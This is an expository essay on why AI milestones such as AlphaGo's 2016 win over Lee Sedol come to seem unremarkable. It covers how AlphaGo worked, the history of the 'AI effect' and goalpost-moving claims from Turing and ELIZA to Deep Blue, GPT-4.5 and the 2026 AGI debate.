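# Shifting Baselines in Perceived AI Progress: How Milestones Such as AlphaGo Come to Seem Unremarkable

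## AlphaGo and the idea of a shifting baseline

A shifting baseline is a standard of what is normal that recent experience keeps resetting, so that a large total change goes unnoticed. The term comes from fisheries science, but it also applies to milestones in artificial intelligence, achievements that people named beforehand or greeted at the time as signs of major progress. The best-documented case is AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Many experts had thought such a win was about ten years away, and ten years after the match it is taught in a university course.

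People disagree about why AI milestones come to seem unremarkable and whether this is a mistake. Some think the public changes its criteria for intelligence once a machine has met them. Others think the old milestones were poor tests of intelligence, so losing interest in them is a correction. A third group worries that people won't notice danger approaching if progress comes in small steps, and a fourth thinks getting used to AI is a sensible response to living with it. AlphaGo is a good place to start because there is a fairly full record of what people expected before the match, felt during it and say about it now.

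### Why Go was hard

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other and can capture the other's stones. The rules take a few minutes to learn.

Computers beat the best humans at chess in 1997 by searching. The program lists its possible moves, the replies, and the replies to those, as far ahead as time allows, and then scores the positions it reaches. Both steps are harder in Go. A game with b legal moves per turn that lasts d turns has about b^d possible sequences of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go, which works out to roughly 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go.

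Scoring positions was the worse problem. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by adding up the pieces, with a queen counting for more than a pawn. In Go a single stone is worth little, and the score depends on which groups of stones will survive. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes how programmers stopped trying to score positions and used Monte Carlo tree search instead. This method plays many random games from the current position and counts how often each candidate move leads to a win. If move A wins 73 percent of its random games and move B wins 54 percent, A is probably better. The program then spends more time on the branches that look promising.

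This worked surprisingly well. In 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, Crazy Stone beat a top professional with a four-stone head start, which Schaeffer and his co-authors judged to be the level of a very strong amateur. They expected programs to match the grand masters eventually but gave no date.

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a program might beat a professional without a handicap in perhaps ten years. It took about a year and a half, as SMARTmania's Czech retrospective *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* points out. Anders Kierulf, who wrote Go software for a living, admitted in *Google's AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player* (2016) to having expected it to take at least five more years, and more likely ten.

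### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo search and added neural networks to guide it. A neural network is a program with a very large number of values that are adjusted by training on examples.

The first was a policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a given position. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves human players chose, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. On positions outside its training data, it predicted the human move 57 percent of the time. The best result from any other research group was 44 percent.

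Predicting human moves is different from winning, so DeepMind made a copy of this network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy slightly more likely to repeat moves from games it won and slightly less likely to repeat moves from games it lost. This is reinforcement learning through self-play. The trained copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games. Without searching ahead, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time.

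DeepMind then trained a value network, which takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of who will win. This was the scoring function that Go programmers had lacked. The first attempt failed because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same final result, so a network trained on whole games memorized them. DeepMind solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking only one position from each.

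During a match, the search tied these parts together. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that passed through the move, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. So a move with a high P gets tried early, but its bonus shrinks with every visit, and eventually the choice depends mostly on Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it once with the value network and once by playing the game out to the end with a small, very fast policy. It averages the two scores and passes the result back up the tree. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

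AlphaGo's search did better with the original network, which imitated human players, than with the stronger version trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a wider range of good moves, while the self-play network had narrowed in on a single move.

### The matches

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in a private match. It won all five formal games, though Fan won two of five faster informal games. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016 in *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), which quoted Lee Sedol, the next opponent, as "confident that I can win." Lee had studied Fan's games and put the program at the level of a top amateur. He may have been right about the October version, but DeepMind had five more months to improve it before the match.

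The match ran from 9 to 15 March in Seoul. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Google wrote on its blog afterwards that the result had surprised everyone, including DeepMind.

People remember the match mostly for move 37 of the second game, which almost all commentators said no human would play. DeepMind put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that this figure is the probability the network trained on human games gave the move. AlphaGo could still play it because of how the search formula works. A low prior probability P delays a move's first try, but if the simulations that pass through the move keep ending well, its estimated value Q rises and the search visits it more often. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. DeepMind also estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance for Lee's move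 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won.

In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none.

### How sudden was it?

Shortly before the Lee match, the researcher Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, reviewed the published data on the version that played Fan Hui and argued that the jump was smaller than it looked.

Much of the argument concerns hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, the graphics chips that run neural networks quickly, which was far more than any earlier Go program had reported. By Brundage's reading, AlphaGo with a single GPU would have been only slightly ahead of its rivals Crazy Stone and Zen. Extra hardware alone raised its Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. Effort also mattered, since DeepMind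 had 15 to 20 people on the project and rival programs had one or two. Those rivals were already improving fast by adding neural networks.

Brundage also doubted that the experts had been as wrong as people said. Nobody had surveyed them rigorously. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, had predicted that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend line of Go programs and predicted a crossover in four years, which was one year off. On this account, the ten-year figure was the guess of some prominent people, and a simple extrapolation was more accurate.

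I find the forecasting half of this more convincing than the hardware half, which

 later results weakened. The version that beat Ke Jie ran on one machine with four specialized chips, and DeepMind put it about three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee. Those chips were built for neural networks, so the comparison is rough, but better hardware can hardly explain the whole gain. Brundage had also named in advance two results that should raise anyone's estimate of the method: reaching the same strength from self-play alone, and winning at other games with the same kind of networks. DeepMind did both within three years.

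### From marvel to coursework

AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, learned without any human games. After three days of training it beat an older version of AlphaGo 100–0, and a version trained for longer won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie. AlphaZero then used the same method to learn chess and shogi, and in 2020 MuZero learned without being given the rules. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Within months of reaching that level, they were far better than the best humans.

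Strong Go programs became free about 18 months after the Lee match, when the open-source engine Leela Zero came out. Human play then started to improve after decades on a plateau. The essayist Henrik Karlsson, drawing on research by Shin, Kim and Kim, reports that about 40 percent of the improvement came from moves players could have memorized from the AI, and the rest from better moves of their own. In 2016 a professional faced AlphaGo as an opponent in a public match, but within a few years any player could consult a stronger program at home.

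The match's tenth anniversary showed how far expectations had moved. In March 2026, Lee took part in a demonstration by the Korean startup Enhans at the Seoul hotel where he had played AlphaGo. He talked to a set of AI agents, which built a playable Go program in about 20 minutes. After a short game, Lee said the program seemed to have surpassed the AlphaGo of 2016, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*. The program's strength came from an existing open-source engine that the agents had built it around. In ten years, play at AlphaGo's level had become a component that software can download.

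In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, perhaps the strongest current Go program. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called it a "surprising, encouraging sign of human capabilities." The Korean press article *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026) reported that Shin had prepared for more than a month and started with two free stones. In 2014 a Go program needed four free stones against a top professional, whereas now the top professional takes two against the program and it is newsworthy when the human wins.

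AI researchers have become less impressed by AlphaGo in a different way. Dean taught it to a reinforcement learning class at Cornell in November 2026 and wrote that it was made of "fairly standard pieces" that most of the students already knew. A twenty-year-old in that class was ten when Lee lost. But people who knew how it worked were less awed from the start. In the documentary about the match, one of DeepMind's engineers calls AlphaGo "a very, very simple program," and Dean basically agrees.

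### Pauly's fish

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks it saw at the start of its career as the natural state and measured losses from there. Because each generation started from a smaller stock than the last, it saw only a modest part of the total decline. In later interviews, old fishers reported catching up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs, and few of the young fishers knew that large fish had once been common.

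Some of this applies directly to AI. People judge a new system against the performance they currently expect, and those expectations shift with the latest systems. Someone who compares each model with the one before it sees a series of modest improvements, and may never compare the newest with what seemed possible in 2015.

The analogy with fisheries breaks down in two places. Pauly's mechanism depends on lost knowledge, because the young fishers had never seen the big fish. With AI, the baseline shifts within a single career and the record is intact. People remember that AlphaGo won, but they lose the sense of how unlikely that seemed. The second difference matters more. In fisheries the old baseline is the right one, since the fish really were there, but it is much less clear that the expectations of 2015 are the right standard for judging AI. If experts were simply wrong about how hard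 Go was, then people who drop that standard have learned something.

### Four judgements that can shift

When people say AlphaGo no longer seems remarkable, they may mean any of four things.

People who call AlphaGo unremarkable may mean that it no longer surprises them. Surprise depends on what a person expected beforehand, so it has to fade once people know that a computer can win at Go. The surprise may also have been excessive at the time, as Brundage argued, and anyone persuaded by the Yamashita forecast has good reason to be less surprised in retrospect.

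People who now call AlphaGo unremarkable may mean they admire it less. Admiration is different from surprise, and Brundage called the win an impressive achievement even if it wasn't sudden. Admiration can fall as people learn how a thing works, or as a stronger version becomes free, but it doesn't have to. Many people admire the first powered flight without being surprised by airplanes.

People who call AlphaGo's win unremarkable may mean that it no longer counts as intelligence. Lee had thought the program was merely calculating probabilities, but after move 37 he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In 2026 he said that human moves carry a player's personality and emotions, and that AI has none: "AI is AI." The two remarks are compatible, but his emphasis has shifted. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still calls move 37 creative but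 says that for true invention an AI would have to invent a game as deep as Go. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, and the psychologists Santoro and Monin have studied a narrower version of it in experiments. Doubts about what the win showed also go back to 2016, when the machine-learning researcher John Langford criticized the claims people were making for it.

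Or they may mean that they can no longer learn anything from it about how near dangerous AI is. The relevant danger here is the "dangerous transition", the period in which AI development passes beyond people's ability to correct it.

Only this last judgement bears directly on safety. Decisions about how much to spend on safety research, whether to slow development, and when a government should step in depend on how likely the danger is and how soon it might come. A person can find AlphaGo dull, think it was never intelligent, and still have a sound estimate of the risk. The other three judgements matter indirectly. For example, a forecaster who is repeatedly surprised by events has a reason to distrust their own forecasts.

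The four also follow different rules over time. Surprise should fade, but the strength of evidence should not. How strongly an event supports a hypothesis depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the event is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and familiarity with the event does not change that ratio. If AlphaGo was a reason in 2016 to think that dangerous AI might come sooner, it is still a reason now, unless someone has since learned something that changes what it showed.

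In 2016, Brundage took a moderate view of how much AlphaGo showed about AI progress. AlphaGo went from amateur to professional strength on more chips alone, which showed that "human-level" is not a natural stopping point and that the whole range of human skill may be narrow enough for a program to cross quickly. But AlphaGo was a narrow system built with a general method, and Brundage thought that progress of that kind did not imply much progress toward general systems, which had not yet had a comparable breakthrough.

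## The view that people keep moving the goalposts

One explanation for why AlphaGo no longer impresses people is that they unfairly move the goalposts, meaning that they change a criterion after a machine has met it, without an independent reason for the change. They name a task as the mark of intelligence, and once a machine learns to do it, they decide that the task never needed intelligence.

The case for this view is fairly strong. Over the past seventy years people have lowered their opinion of checkers, chess, Go, translation and conversation as tests of intelligence, and they have hardly ever raised it. If they were only learning which tasks take intelligence, a machine's success should sometimes have made them think more highly of the task. They also apply the stricter standard only to machines. People didn't think less of Garry Kasparov's mind when a computer beat him at chess. And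 they have an obvious motive, since they think cleverness is a large part of what makes them special. The blogger Scott Alexander has compiled a long list of fallen milestones. In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in Scientific American in November 2025, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard recounts a friend's version of the argument, which is that most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

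But it is easier to accuse a particular person of moving the goalposts than to prove it. You need a statement they made before the machine succeeded, a conflicting one from afterward, and some reason to think they didn't learn anything in between that justified the change. Such pairs of statements are surprisingly rare.

### From Turing to "Tesler's theorem"

The idea is older than AI. In a 1948 report, the mathematician Alan Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". So one person might call a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, would not.

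Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, reads this as an early account of the AI effect, and thinks it is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as judges in his later test, since experts on machines would explain the intelligence away. It's less clear that Turing thought the experts would be mistaken. If intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, someone who learns a machine's rules and stops seeing intelligence in it hasn't made an error.

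Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the same reaction and was in favour of it. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) presented a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. Once someone explains such a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum said the purpose of his paper was to cause exactly this re-evaluation of ELIZA, and that "few programs ever needed it more", though people often quote the passage as a complaint about unfair critics.

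ELIZA looked for keywords and applied templates to the sentence around them. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", take whatever stood between them, and put it into "What makes you think I ... you". It had no information about hatred or about the person typing. Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. The user supplied most of the understanding, so anyone who learned this had a good reason to stop calling ELIZA intelligent.

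The historian Pamela McCorduck made the classic statement of this complaint in *Machines Who Think* (1979). Every time somebody got a computer to do something like play good checkers, she wrote, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". In the second edition (2004), she also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorbed the successful AI programs they found useful, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they had failed to solve.

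The chorus of critics and the odd paradox are different complaints. The critics deny that a program thinks, while the paradox is about which field gets the credit, and it could happen even if everyone agreed that the program was brilliant. *Quote*, O'Toole's (2024) message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, collects dated versions of these sayings, many of them about credit. For instance, Donald Michie reported in 1971 that his colleague Bertram Raphael had defined AI as a collective name for problems that we don't yet know how to solve properly by computer. O'Toole gives the example of programs for algebra and calculus, which did so well that they became part of the study of algorithms.

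The best-known saying mixes up the two complaints. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." In *CV*, the account of his career on his website, Tesler says that what he actually said, around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's wording is about how researchers label their work, whereas Tesler's is about people who think only humans are intelligent and so have to call whatever a machine does something else. He said that they treat animals the same way. But the correction rests on Tesler's own memory, and the earliest printed use of his preferred wording in O'Toole's list is from 2017.

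The line "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" is even less well sourced. Many people credit it to John McCarthy, who named the field. He may have said it, but nobody has produced a text in which he does. O'Toole found the line in books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman, all of which cite the same 2012 article. The earliest attribution he could find was by Bertrand Meyer in October 2011, the month McCarthy died.

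A poll is sometimes cited as evidence that the public behaves as Tesler described. Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson (2024) surveyed 1,527 American adults in November 2023 for *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence*. Only 31 percent counted navigation apps as AI and 38 percent counted translation tools, compared with 61 percent for chatbots. The pollsters conclude that people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. But they asked only once, so the poll can't show whether the people who don't count navigation apps as AI ever did. Familiarity also can't fully explain the results, because only 58 percent counted humanoid robots that can hold a conversation, which hardly anyone owns.

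### Chess before and after Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov, the world chess champion, in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. People wrote plenty about computers and chess both before and after that win, so if they moved the goalposts, that writing should show it.

Some people had treated chess as a serious barrier. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus tried to explain why machines could play checkers but not chess. The mathematician Seymour Papert called his explanation a muddle in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an essay now online at Daily Papert.

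After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, many writers were sure that it meant little. An essay published that year on the Washington Examiner's website said that Deep Blue's brute-force calculation "is not artificial intelligence", because real AI would try to copy human thinking. In 1998, the logician Selmer Bringsjord published an article titled "Chess Is Too Easy". According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he accepted that computers might one day regularly beat grandmasters but argued that they would never be people's intellectual equals. An essayist in The American Scholar went further and wrote that "the computer does not play chess at all".

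Dreyfus and Bringsjord are different people, so the large difference between their views doesn't show that either of them moved the goalposts. Suppose that in 1990 half of all philosophers thought world-class chess required intelligence and half thought it didn't. After 1997 the first half might decide that Deep Blue was intelligent, or say nothing, while the second half wrote essays arguing that it wasn't. A reader who remembered the first group's opinions and read the second group's essays would think the goalposts had moved, even though nobody had changed their criterion.

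The better test is to follow individuals, and they went in several directions.

Hofstadter is the clearest case of someone changing the criterion. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. Tesler's saying, which Hofstadter himself made famous, describes this kind of reversal. The change was fair if he had a reason for it other than the machine's success. He seems to have had one, because his conjecture was about how a machine would have to play chess, and Deep Blue played differently. His reason would be more convincing if he had said beforehand that a machine relying on massive search wouldn't count.

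Someone else saw the same evidence that month and kept the criterion. In a February 1996 story in The Spokesman-Review, a designer of an early chess program admitted having been wrong to expect that a program would need a grandmaster's selectivity, since brute force had been enough. The designer still concluded, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." The philosopher John Searle said "Baloney" to that. But Searle can't have moved the goalposts, because he had never agreed that winning a game would show that a machine thinks. He had argued for years that running a program is never enough to produce a mind, and he said much the same in 2011 when IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

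McCarthy is the person most often quoted on the unfairness of the critics, but he also dismissed Deep Blue. In the 1960s the Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly geneticists use to study heredity. In a draft paper, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had "rarely pursued scientific objectives" and had become more like a sport and a business. Deep Thought had just beaten its first grandmaster, using millions of times as much computation as its opponent. Eight years later, reviewing a book on computer chess in *AI as Sport* (1997), McCarthy called Deep Blue's win the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and "a major sporting event". Because he held the same opinion before and after the victory, his dismissal is a poor example of the AI effect, and his reasons are part of a serious argument that chess was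 a poor test.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott did change his mind, though only about how soon computers would challenge the best human chess players. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted that after the 1996 match he had told his students this would take many years. He also noticed people "rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue wasn't actually intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a machine can lack intelligence in whatever sense a philosopher has in mind and still show that computers are improving faster than experts expected. If moving the goalposts does any practical harm, it is probably when people treat a judgment about a machine's intelligence as a forecast of AI progress.

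Kasparov's experience fits Turing's 1948 remark. During the match, he took one of Deep Blue's moves as a sign of intelligence, but according to Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, a later explanation was that a glitch caused it.

### The Turing test before and after GPT-4.5

In 1950 Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell which was which. In March 2025 researchers at the University of California San Diego ran a test of this kind with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. Judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Béchard writes that this "barely made the news".

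Hardly anyone cared when a machine finally passed the Turing test, and the test's history makes that indifference look bad. Gonçalves explains that Turing was originally happy to use chess to test machine intelligence. In 1949 two of his critics, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, dismissed chess because it was bound by rules, and demanded mastery of human language instead. Turing built his test around conversation largely to meet their objection, so the sceptics had chosen the test themselves.

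Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before this happened, that learning and using language takes no intelligence. Searle is part of the answer. His Chinese Room argument of 1980 imagined a man who produces perfect Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word, and he argued that fluent output therefore doesn't prove understanding. He didn't say that people use language without intelligence, so the question still has some force. But the main objection to the Turing test was already 45 years old when GPT-4.5 passed the test.

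AI researchers had also turned against practical versions of the test long before 2025. From the early 1990s the businessman Hugh Loebner ran an annual prize for chatbots in Turing's name, and simple programs in the style of ELIZA kept winning it. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". That year Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful". Minsky had praised Turing's paper in 1967, but for its replies to objections against machine intelligence, which is compatible with despising the contest. So the people who set the conversation test in 1949 and those who shrugged at the result in 2025 were different people, and the researchers who rejected the test in between did so while machines were still failing it badly.

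Gonçalves thinks that the researchers of 1995 misread Turing, who had offered a thought experiment, not a contest. But if Turing never meant his test as an exam, a machine that passes it hasn't automatically met his standard. Gonçalves still thinks the result taught scientists that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules.

Turing expected the goalposts to move in the machines' favour. He predicted that by the end of the twentieth century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction.

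### An experiment that began with AlphaGo

Quotations alone are limited evidence that people keep moving the goalposts, because nobody knows how the people quoted were chosen. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, tested the idea in controlled experiments. According to Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, they became interested when AlphaGo was beating the top Go players and people reacted defensively. "The talk would gravitate to what the AI couldn't yet do," Santoro said.

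The researchers drew up a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were things that AI could also do to some extent, such as using logic, using language, doing computations, remembering things and recognizing faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as holding beliefs, being moral, having a sense of humor, having a personality and feeling love. They checked the division by asking 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the first ten and large for the others.

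In the main experiment, about 800 people read one of two articles. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the rest read about the remarkable attributes of trees. They all then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. People who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes than those who had read about trees.

Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 participants. One tested whether the effect came merely from thinking of something non-human in human terms, and another tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, simply mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect. Simmons's article and the researchers' summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology report the direction of the effect but not its size, so it is unclear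 from them whether the shift was large enough to matter outside the laboratory.

The researchers didn't predict their most interesting result. If people move the goalposts in the way Tesler described, reading about AI should make them think that logic and language matter less. Participants instead rated the shared attributes as just as essential as before, and rated love and morality as more essential. Santoro noted that participants "didn't say logic is less central to human nature", even though machines may now be better at it. Logic did become less important relative to the other traits, which gives the goalposts view partial support. But the charge is that people respond to a machine acquiring a skill by denying that the skill matters, and the participants didn't do that.

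Santoro and Monin also asked what is essential to being human, whereas the question about AlphaGo is what counts as intelligence. Someone can think that love is central to human life and still call a Go program intelligent. The experiments compared groups who had read different articles, so they measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, not of years of living with AI.

The studies took place before ChatGPT, when a sense of humor still clearly counted as a human trait. In the SPSP summary, Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who now use these systems every day still feel threatened or will get used to the threat.

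### The 2026 dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues published a comment in *Nature* arguing that human-level AI had already arrived. Their argument is the most ambitious form of the goalposts view, because it implies that most experts are refusing to recognize that such AI exists.

The argument is that we infer a colleague's understanding from what they say and do, and should judge machines the same way. Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. According to the comment, the leading language models had reached the first two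 levels, and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much less evidence.

They then argued that critics who raise the usual objections hold machines to a higher standard than humans. Critics object that models make things up and have no bodies, but people have false memories, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. Mikhail Belkin, one of the four, thinks emotion plays a part because the subject "challenges human exceptionalism".

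The replies disagree about whether it is legitimate to consider how a machine produces its behaviour. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argued that it is. In Vannacci's view, intelligence is the best explanation we have of what people do because we don't fully know how human minds work. But we do know how language models work, since engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci argued that this explains their behaviour without intelligence. Vannacci is like the second man in Turing's 1948 example, who has found out the rules.

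He would accept that a machine was intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. This is a serious weakness in his argument, because any machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism, so a machine that people understood well could never qualify, however capable it was. Leon Bergen, another of the comment's authors, also points out a factual problem: researchers know how they trained these models but lack a detailed account of how the abilities emerged.

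The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the argument in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A big enough table listing a reply to every possible input could pass any typed test, he wrote, and nobody would call the table intelligent. So behaviour alone can't be the criterion, and it's reasonable to use everything we know about where the behaviour came from. Maudlin compares this to buying fruit in a grocery store, where a glance is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit was grown, but not once you know that many people are making convincing fakes. He would be more willing to attribute intelligence to a silicon alien that had evolved than to a computer that engineers had built to produce the right outputs.

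Maudlin hasn't moved any goalposts. Turing himself discussed the giant table in a 1952 radio broadcast, so the objection is almost as old as the test. When another commenter asked whether sufficiently good performance could ever persuade him by itself, Maudlin said no. But this means no milestone could change his mind, so his refusal to be moved by one is not evidence of how capable AI has become.

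Others accused Chen and his colleagues of shifting the definition themselves. Daniel Story, also commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that they first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do. They later call the objection that many of those tasks involve moving a body an anthropocentric bias, although their definition was a comparison with humans.

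Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, made the same accusation on a larger scale. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, used to mean flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They say that in recent years some people, encouraged by commercial incentives, have weakened the term so that strong scores on standard tests, or the ability to do a large share of paid work, would qualify. Chen and his colleagues also blame commerce, but they think it raised the standard, because industry leaders ask for perfect reliability and revolutionary discoveries. Both explanations could be right about different companies.

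A lot of money depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Béchard reports that under an agreement revised in October 2025, Microsoft keeps the right to use OpenAI's technology first until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and that a panel of experts must then verify the claim. To do so, the panel will have to decide what counts as AGI.

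Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI's success on open mathematical problems, arguing that these were isolated and sometimes obscure, and that models had mostly recombined existing techniques. A machine could meet that objection by solving a famous problem with a new method. The critics could still raise the other objections they have already put in writing, such as unreliability under unfamiliar conditions. But if they responded to the proof with a new objection, it would be much easier to accuse them of moving the goalposts.

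## The view that the old milestones were poor tests of intelligence

People sometimes have a good reason to change a criterion for intelligence after a machine meets it, because the machine has shown that the criterion was a bad one. Chess, Go and conversation looked like tests of intelligence because a person needs general intelligence to do them well, but a machine may not. If a program can do one of these tasks in some narrower way, people who then consider it a weaker test of intelligence have learned something about the task.

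This would also explain why opinions of these tasks as tests of intelligence have nearly always gone down. Before any machine could play chess, every chess player anyone had met was generally intelligent, so people naturally assumed that chess took general intelligence. A chess program can weaken that assumption by revealing another way to play, though it can't show that the human way doesn't work. So even honest people would mostly lower their opinion of a task after a machine succeeds at it.

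### Skill without general intelligence

Microsoft researcher John Langford objected to the excitement over AlphaGo in 2016. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, he wrote that mastering Go was "a great accomplishment, but it is quite far from everything." Langford thought Go happened to suit the method, since researchers had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search worked unusually well in the game. It was therefore unclear whether AlphaGo's success would carry over to other board games. He also noted that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games did poorly on about a quarter of them. He guessed that it explored only locally, trying small variations on what it already did, and so never found rewards that took a long series of deliberate steps to reach.

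DeepMind soon answered the doubt about other board games with AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi by the same method. The objection about exploration lasted much longer. A Go program has a complete list of legal moves and a clear result at the end, and few situations outside games provide both.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, developed this kind of complaint into a theory. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and defines intelligence as that efficiency. Designers can make a system as skilled as they like by building in enough knowledge or giving it enough experience. For example, one of AlphaGo's networks trained on 30 million games, whereas a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. By Chollet's definition, Lee Sedol could be more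 intelligent than the program that beat him, because he gained his skill from far less experience.

Chollet also directly answers the charge that people move the goalposts. He argues that nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can safely infer that they are intelligent. We cannot infer this about a program, because its designers may have supplied the intelligence. Hernández-Orallo (2016) makes the same point in *AI Evaluation* when he suggests that it was Deep Blue's research team, with the help of a powerful computer, that defeated Kasparov. Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is the task of learning new skills across a broad range.

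This argument applies better to Deep Blue than to later systems. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so it's harder to credit its designers with its knowledge of Go. Chollet can still say that it learned inefficiently, but that is a weaker criticism than saying it didn't learn.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell describes four fallacies, three of which help explain why people keep picking bad tests of intelligence. One is to treat every narrow success as a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

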